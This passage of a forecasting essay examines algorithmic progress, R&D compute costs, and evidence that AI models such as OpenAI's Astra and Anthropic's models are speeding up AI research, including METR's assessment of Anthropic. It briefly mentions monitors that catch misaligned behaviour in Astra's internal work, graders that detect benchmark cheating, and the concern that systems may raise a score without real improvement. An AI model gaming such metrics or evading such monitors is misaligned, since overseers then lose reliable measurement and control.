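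Compute is still the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, more than most tasks cost to write. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at around $19 billion for 2026. Dwarkesh Patel's dilemma starts from the market for training tasks, but spending in that market is also evidence about past gains, since some of the apparent improvement in models' ability to learn comes from better training material.

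### How fast methods have improved

Forecasters rarely have figures for research labour, so they usually measure the gain in efficiency it produced. They multiply training compute by this gain to get effective compute. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises twentyfold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known early estimate of efficiency. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data and the error on standard collections of text. They then took the formula from Hoffmann's team, which predicts error from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and let each count for more as time passed:

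N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

If b is positive, a model trained on a billion tokens in 2020 performs as if it had more data than a model trained on a billion tokens in 2015. Fitting a and b to the results indicated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given error about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better algorithms. How much a new method helps depends on how much compute the developer already has, so they averaged each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5 to 40%. For the step from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, scale accounted for about 93%. These shares are uncertain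 because developers tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets together. The analysis also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual inventions behind these gains by removing them from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the effects of some improvements overlapped.

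Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000 times over roughly a decade. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, their results give this division:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's advice | 352 times |
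| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

In orders of magnitude, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. Both help mainly at large scale, so measured efficiency can keep rising for years after an invention just because developers train larger models. A series of ever-larger transformers with the same design would seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer.

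GPT-3 was already a transformer, so its successors could not gain the factor of 352 again. The other two rows multiply to about 10, a much smaller gain than the headline figures suggest for methods found after GPT-3. However, the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the results across several orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning, where OpenAI made much of its later progress.

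Ho has since raised his estimate. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, his best guess is that all improvements in training, including post-training, together raise efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He concedes that the evidence is poor. Parker Whitfill has shown that the 2024 paper's approach could overstate growth by as much as nine times, because it assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time.

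A simpler check is to compare two of OpenAI's own models. The open model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU exam. Ho calculates that this implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. Part of that gain may come from larger models that produced training data for gpt-oss-20b, and the comparison leaves out the compute those larger models used.

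Ho now thinks that most of the gain may be due to better data, which would make the name "algorithmic progress" misleading. Patel and Han tested this for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 by training small models with different combinations of public datasets and recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, about half Ho's original rate.

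The better datasets came mostly from engineers filtering the same public web pages more cleverly, rather than from paid experts writing new material. Large models may benefit less from such filtering, since they can learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han point out that many new recipes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

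*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against taking comfort from the several published estimates near three or four times a year, because some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. It is still useful to see what the two rates would mean for OpenAI's generations:

| Step | Increase in training compute | Efficiency gain at 3 times a year | Efficiency gain at 10 times a year | Compute's share of the total |
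|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 70 times | 21 times | 620 times | 40 to 58% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2 times | 14 times | 250 times | 11 to 21% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 25 times | 3 times | 12 times | 57 to 73% |

The shares are calculated in orders of magnitude, and the compute figures are middle estimates with wide ranges. Methods and data contributed most to GPT-5, as expected, since it improved greatly with little extra training compute. The efficiency columns only apply an industry-wide rate to the time between releases, so they can't show whether OpenAI's researchers made faster or slower progress than the industry. The tenfold rate probably fits the recent steps better than the first, because it includes the gains from reasoning.

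### What the experiments cost

Better methods also depend on compute, as well as human thought. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Press reports of documents for investors gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. The documents dated from September, so they included projections for the rest of the year.

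Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6% of this money paid for the final runs of released models. The remaining $4.5 billion or so went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 22.6% and 12.3% on final runs. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, so final runs probably made up a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

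For every dollar OpenAI spent on training models it would release, it spent about nine on other work, much of it on finding out how to train them. Much of that expense arises because researchers can't tell in advance which ideas will work. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. A cleverer researcher might need fewer experiments, but someone still has to run a large one to find out whether an idea works at scale.

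The budget therefore shows that the search for methods was expensive, but not how much the researchers contributed to its success. OpenAI's final training run would have produced a worse model without the earlier experiments, and those experiments would have been of little use without people to choose them and interpret the results.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists describe this kind of joint work with a production function, which gives the output for any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs, research labour L and research compute K:

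F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research and γ sets the weight of compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is well above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other. When σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits the lab's research, however much it has of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

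Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, from wages, compute prices, staff numbers and computing budgets at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used much more of it per employee. If the labs were responding to the prices, σ is about 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

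But the labs may have bought more compute because their experiments had to grow along with their models. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the best current model. Research compute that is enough for 100 such experiments is enough for only one after the models have grown a hundredfold. They estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

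The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout. As a result, the number of large experiments a lab could run never changes in their data, even though the second version is about that number. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024 suggests that OpenAI spent nine times as much outside its final runs as on them. The estimates of σ would not be affected if the true ratio were different but constant, but they could be badly wrong if it changed over the years. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

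A small example shows why the record of past progress is so little help. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year and their chips about 3.3-fold. Suppose that both triple, that γ is one half, and that the lab starts with one unit of each:

| σ | Research after staff and compute both triple | Research if staff grow 100-fold and compute stays at one unit |
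|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 3 | 35 |

The middle column is the same in every row, so someone who sees research triple each year can't tell whether the growth came from new staff, new chips or both. These explanations lead to different predictions only when one input grows without the other. If AI systems suddenly supplied the equivalent of 100 times as many researchers without more chips, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates imply either 35 times as much research or no more than before.

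An experiment could separate the effects of research labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each, perhaps with AI agents in place of extra staff. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

Until someone does this, budgets give a rough answer. If a lab spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on people should be about as productive as the last dollar it spends on compute. In that case, if both inputs grow at the same rate, each input's share of the research budget is also its share of the credit for growth. In Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, staff costs are about a quarter of each company's combined spending on staff and research compute. In an older estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers' pay is around a third of the cost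 of developing a model.

If we take a third as the figure for OpenAI, growth in its research staff would account for 14 to 20% of the rise in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 26 to 30% from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 9 to 14% from GPT-5 to Astra. These figures are very rough, because they leave out the outside experts and OpenAI may not have divided its budget well. They also cover only the effect of adding people to an existing staff, not the total contribution of human labour, since no experiments would have been run without people.

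### Dependence on people as evidence

The heavy use of human labour shows that the models weren't improving themselves during most of this period. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, which they consider very safe for the years up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5 depended on thousands of people, although AI now does a growing share of the work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents is doubling roughly every month.

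Past dependence on human researchers doesn't show that AGI is far away. Until AI systems can do the research, people have to do it, whether AGI is two years off or fifty. This dependence is about as likely in either case, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. The amount of effort behind GPT-5 is also a poor guide, because OpenAI was racing its competitors and would have hired many people even if the remaining problems were easy.

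Cunningham and colleagues assume for their calculations that efficiency and research inputs, meaning people and compute together, have both tripled each year. On those figures, efficiency rises in proportion to all the research done so far. If inputs stopped growing, efficiency would improve by about 1.7 times in the next year, 1.4 times in the year after and 1.3 times in the third, instead of tripling each year. Part of the steady improvement from one GPT to the next thus came from growth in research effort. A forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that this growth will continue, but OpenAI can't keep tripling its human staff for many more years.

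The returns so far also don't show how much research is left before AGI. They would look the same whether efficiency had to rise tenfold or a billionfold. AGI might also depend on a discovery that ordinary efficiency gains don't bring any closer, such as a way for models to retain what they learn.

The kind of work that remains may matter more than the amount. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, observes that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind an automated researcher could find just by training on different selections of text and comparing the results. Teaching a model a profession seems harder to automate if it requires records of people doing the job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for data would slow an acceleration driven by AI research but not stop it.

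Even a small remainder of human work could hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research a lab could do with unlimited compute if AI could perform only a share α of the tasks:

maximum research = L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is again human labour, while σ now measures how well one research task can substitute for another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the tasks allows at most 4 times as much research as people could do alone. The limit is 100 times if 90% of the tasks are automated, and 10,000 times if 99% are. If the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the three limits are 2, 10 and 100 times.

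## Whether the models are taking over the research

A forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of the research people still have to do, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this in 2026. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would occur if AI systems did all the research needed to build better AI systems. OpenAI published two pieces about RSI on 6 September alone, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it seemed to be the company's "new AGI" (Willison, 2026).

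### What earlier models did for later ones

Models have helped to train GPT models since InstructGPT, when a second model scored the answers of the one being trained. Fried reports that OpenAI called Astra its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. "Supervising" could mean anything from grading answers, which saves contractors' time, to noticing that a training run is going wrong and deciding how to repair it, which is the work of some of the company's most experienced engineers. OpenAI's statement doesn't distinguish between these jobs, so it is weak evidence about how much skilled work the models took over.

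People could still intervene in at least one part of the process. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes automatic monitors that covered all internal work in which an Astra model used tools. The monitors checked for misaligned behavior and paged staff who could stop the work.

The best evidence of what GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 contributed to Astra is how much OpenAI's researchers spent on coding agents. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI figures showing that the heaviest tenth of users among them went from about $1,000 worth of agent use a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI's best released model was GPT-5.5 when the summer began and GPT-5.6 Sol when it ended. These two models, or unreleased ones such as early versions of Astra, must have done most of the agents' work.

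The median researcher spent much less, just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). Latent Space calculates that an hour of Astra's work costs about $6 at the public price. At that rate, $600 buys 100 hours, enough to run about four agents day and night. Spending $600 a day over 250 working days comes to $150,000 per researcher, as much as many engineers earn.

These figures measure how much the researchers use agents, which may be only weakly related to how much faster the research goes, because agents cost as much to run on a bad idea as on a good one.

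### The automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have systems able to do AI research at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. When Astra came out on 3 September 2026, Latent Space reported him saying that it was finally the automated intern he had wanted. Three days later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) confirmed that the company had reached the first goal and still aimed to reach the second by March 2028.

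OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, but outsiders had similar impressions of the model. Latent Space's writers had Astra choose and train models, label data, watch training runs and restart the ones that failed, often with 20 to 50 agents working in parallel. They compared it to a junior AI engineer who would cost $200 to $1,000 a day. Astra did the work for about $100 over two days. They concluded that it could automate much of OpenAI's AI engineering. The writers are enthusiasts who had early access, and their account leaves out the cost of checking the results.

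The word "intern" fits because an intern usually works on a question somebody else picked. OpenAI acknowledges that people still set its research priorities and that its research overall has sped up less than one might expect from the figures on agent use.

### OpenAI's tests of self-improvement

OpenAI also rates each new model's ability to speed up AI research under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities. Astra did not reach the High level. In the 2025 version, High meant that a model helped OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Astra can therefore count as OpenAI's research intern without reaching High.

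One of the tests behind this rating uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), clearly better than Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. In six of the tasks, the model has to rediscover misaligned behavior or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. A bug can waste an entire experiment, so an agent that finds it early saves both compute and researchers' time.

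In another test, KernelGen, the model writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. The kernels are for OpenAI's own chips, so there is presumably little public code to copy. OpenAI reports that Astra performed strongly. Faster kernels let a company do more training with the same hardware.

In the NanoGPT test, a model gets one H100 chip and tries to shorten the training of a small language model. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

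score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it cuts the original time by that much and is about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than Sol. But OpenAI cautions that this small setup doesn't show that a model can design, derisk and operate a frontier pretraining run. This is a serious limitation, since many improvements that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

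PostTrainBench Lite covers the next stage of training. A model gets a small open-source model that has only been pretrained, one chip, internet access and five hours. It has to choose the training data and method itself. Its score compares the result with the version that the small model's own developer released after instruction tuning:

score = (new result − pretrained result) ÷ (developer's result − pretrained result)

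If the pretrained model gets 20% on a mathematics test, the developer's version 60% and the AI's version 50%, the AI's score is 0.75. Scores can't go above 1, so this test can't show whether an AI is better at post-training than the people who normally do it. Another model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a zero if it finds any.

All these tests give the model a goal and a way to measure progress toward it. They are a good guide to how much engineering a model could take over, but none of them tests whether it can decide which project deserves $100 million worth of experiments. They also become outdated quickly. OpenAI introduced this set with GPT-5.6 Sol because models were nearing the top score on one older test and another included problems that were impossible under the test conditions. Kinniment and colleagues also report that public models are rapidly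 getting better at AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders need a company's own records to find out whether AI is speeding up its research as a whole. METR obtained many of these records from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and published the best outside evidence so far from any AI lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but took no payment from the company.

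Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
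| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If the pace did double, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. The earlier pace was already fast, because that period began at about the time progress accelerated across the industry, according to Epoch AI.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

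METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

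Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been especially useful for predicting 2027.

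One reason to trust METR is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it.

METR and Anthropic also differ on how far the acceleration has already gone. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.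 In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

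### How much faster the researchers would have to be

AI must speed up researchers by much more than two times to double a lab's overall pace. Cotra explains why with a calculation in three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods. Suppose each adds half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast. To double the total from one order to two without faster growth in compute, methods must add one and a half, three times as much as before. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
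2. Finding methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on its old path, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour. For two to three times the output, it takes four to nine times as much.
3. The easiest discoveries come first. After several months at the faster pace, the remaining ones take more work, so the gain in labour may now have to be about tenfold.

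A tenfold gain means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their gain at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of this. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

The second step assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If they could barely do this, even a hundred times as much labour would not have doubled the pace. METR's finding, if correct, is therefore evidence against the tightest limits on what extra labour can achieve, though it doesn't rule out a looser limit. The agents may also have helped by making better use of the compute, for example by finding bugs before an experiment ran.

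### Whether the finding carries over to OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but METR's assessment doesn't cover them. OpenAI's staff, chips and research priorities differ from Anthropic's, so the same agents could save more time at one lab than at the other. Anthropic may also have had room to catch up in areas where OpenAI was already strong.

OpenAI's released models show a smaller acceleration, if any. On Epoch AI's index, they gained about 17 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, which is close to the earlier period in METR's comparison. Their pace then fell to about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's tasks, however, GPT models' estimated time horizons doubled about 1.3 times as fast between GPT-5 and Astra as between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

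Released models may give an incomplete picture, however. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Recent internal models helped raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. OpenAI may have unreleased models that would change its figures similarly.

### Patel's change of mind

In December 2025 Patel argued that models that couldn't learn on the job were unlikely to automate AI research. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He now thinks AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

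Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations that describe fluid flow, in 88 hours.

Ord objects that although AI systems can prove theorems, they have shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand something, and a long list of settled conjectures may not help them much. An AI company mainly wants training methods that work, so a system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could be very valuable.

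The transformer was invented in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Well before 2017, many researchers knew about attention, the technique at its center, which lets a network compare distant parts of a text directly. A tireless AI that had read the whole literature might have invented the transformer sooner, but the example benefits from hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many other promising ideas, and they couldn't have known which one would still help with thousands of times as much compute.

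Several readers objected to the essay. One doubted that Patel used the models in a real job, because he used them in his own and saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel agreed that models are still worse than people at almost everything, but replied that his forecast depends only on them becoming very good at AI research.

Cindy Wu argued that before a system can improve a score automatically, someone has to choose a score that measures the right thing. The system may also find ways to raise the score without getting better at what people wanted. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work of building AGI.

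Patel answers that good measures already exist. In pretraining, researchers can measure the prediction error on text that the model hasn't seen. They could also test how fast a model masters a new video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that good learning methods tend to be useful beyond the tasks that led to them. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works for text and images of all kinds. OpenAI developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple programs, and those models now help in many other fields.

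The history of the GPT models only partly supports this answer. GPT-4.5 disappointed at coding despite its extra pretraining, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 didn't regard even Astra's near-perfect score as AGI. Measures like these can guide research for a while, but someone has to notice when they stop being useful and replace them.

Wu also doubted that AI could automate the production of training data. Patel replied that AI researchers can improve pretraining data without being experts in anything else. That reply is less convincing for the training tasks that labs pay lawyers and doctors to write.

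### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Two weeks later, Patel brought together two researchers with very different forecasts for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is automated very quickly. Patel asked how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, meaning a rapid acceleration that produces AI more capable than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

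Erdil says they differ mainly on whether better software alone could cause the explosion. In that scenario, a company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, but its AI researchers find more efficient methods, which produce better AI researchers, and so on. Erdil doubts that this would continue for long enough to bring, for example, ten years of progress in six months. That would be 20 times the normal pace, whereas METR estimates that Anthropic has reached about twice its old pace.

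The experiments could decide whether this feedback speeds up or dies out. In an example with invented numbers, it takes six months to double the efficiency of the company's methods. Each doubling then doubles the amount of AI labour it can run, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last:

| Effect of twice the AI labour on the speed of research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
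|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research goes twice as fast | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.5 months |
| Research goes 1.41 times as fast, because experiments don't increase | 6 months | 6.4 months | 6.8 months | 7.2 months |

In the first row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If nothing stopped this, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. In the second row, the AI researchers are just as good, but labour and experiments matter equally and only labour grows, so progress gradually slows down. Someone who expects an explosion can reply that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would move the company back toward the first row. Skeptics can answer that a method for the largest models still has to be tested on a very large model.

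Judgement about what to study could be another limit. People at OpenAI still choose its research priorities, and models did badly at this kind of judgement when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. If AI systems remain poor at choosing projects, people will have to review their proposals, and the time this takes will limit the pace of research. Patel expects this to matter less because in AI research an experiment often shows whether an idea was good. But a large experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so even a company with excellent AI engineers can test only a few ideas at that scale.

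The forecasts also depend on how well progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to other work. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much where correctness is harder to verify. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. If he is right, AI that is strong mainly in AI research would soon be strong at other work too. But if fixing the weaknesses takes years of experience in real workplaces, AI could do nearly all the research at an AI lab long before it could do most other jobs.

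The two men agree on much else, including that the risk of an explosion is high enough that the world needs a serious plan. Their forecasts for 2027 differ more clearly than their probabilities do. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any computer game sold on Steam and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What automated research does to the GPT timeline

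Forecasters who extrapolate from GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are relying on a period when people did nearly all the research. Once models do much of the research, each model will also affect how quickly the next can be built, so the time between past generations will no longer be a reliable guide to when the next will arrive.

Patel imagines the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took a little over six years, happening in one. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-3 and Astra are about 14 doublings apart, though they come from different sets of tasks. Fitting 14 doublings into a year would require one every 26 days, about four times the current pace. Version numbers would also become even less useful, since OpenAI could release several GPT-7.x models in the time it once took to train one model.

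A faster pace may not last. Cotra points out that the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate while new discoveries get harder. Unless compute grows faster, AI's contribution has to keep increasing to sustain even a doubled pace. Progress would slow again if models stopped getting better at research, but the pace could soon be well above double if they keep improving quickly. Extending the 2026 trend in a straight line is therefore almost as risky as extending the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

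The share of research that AI leads might be more informative than release dates. Patel cites Anthropic's report that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. However, models probably took over the easiest work first, and the rest may be much harder to automate.

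OpenAI may also choose to move more slowly than it could. Fortune quotes the company as admitting that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI." If OpenAI holds back a capable model for safety reasons, as it did for a time with Astra, the time between releases will depend on that decision as well as on the speed of the research.
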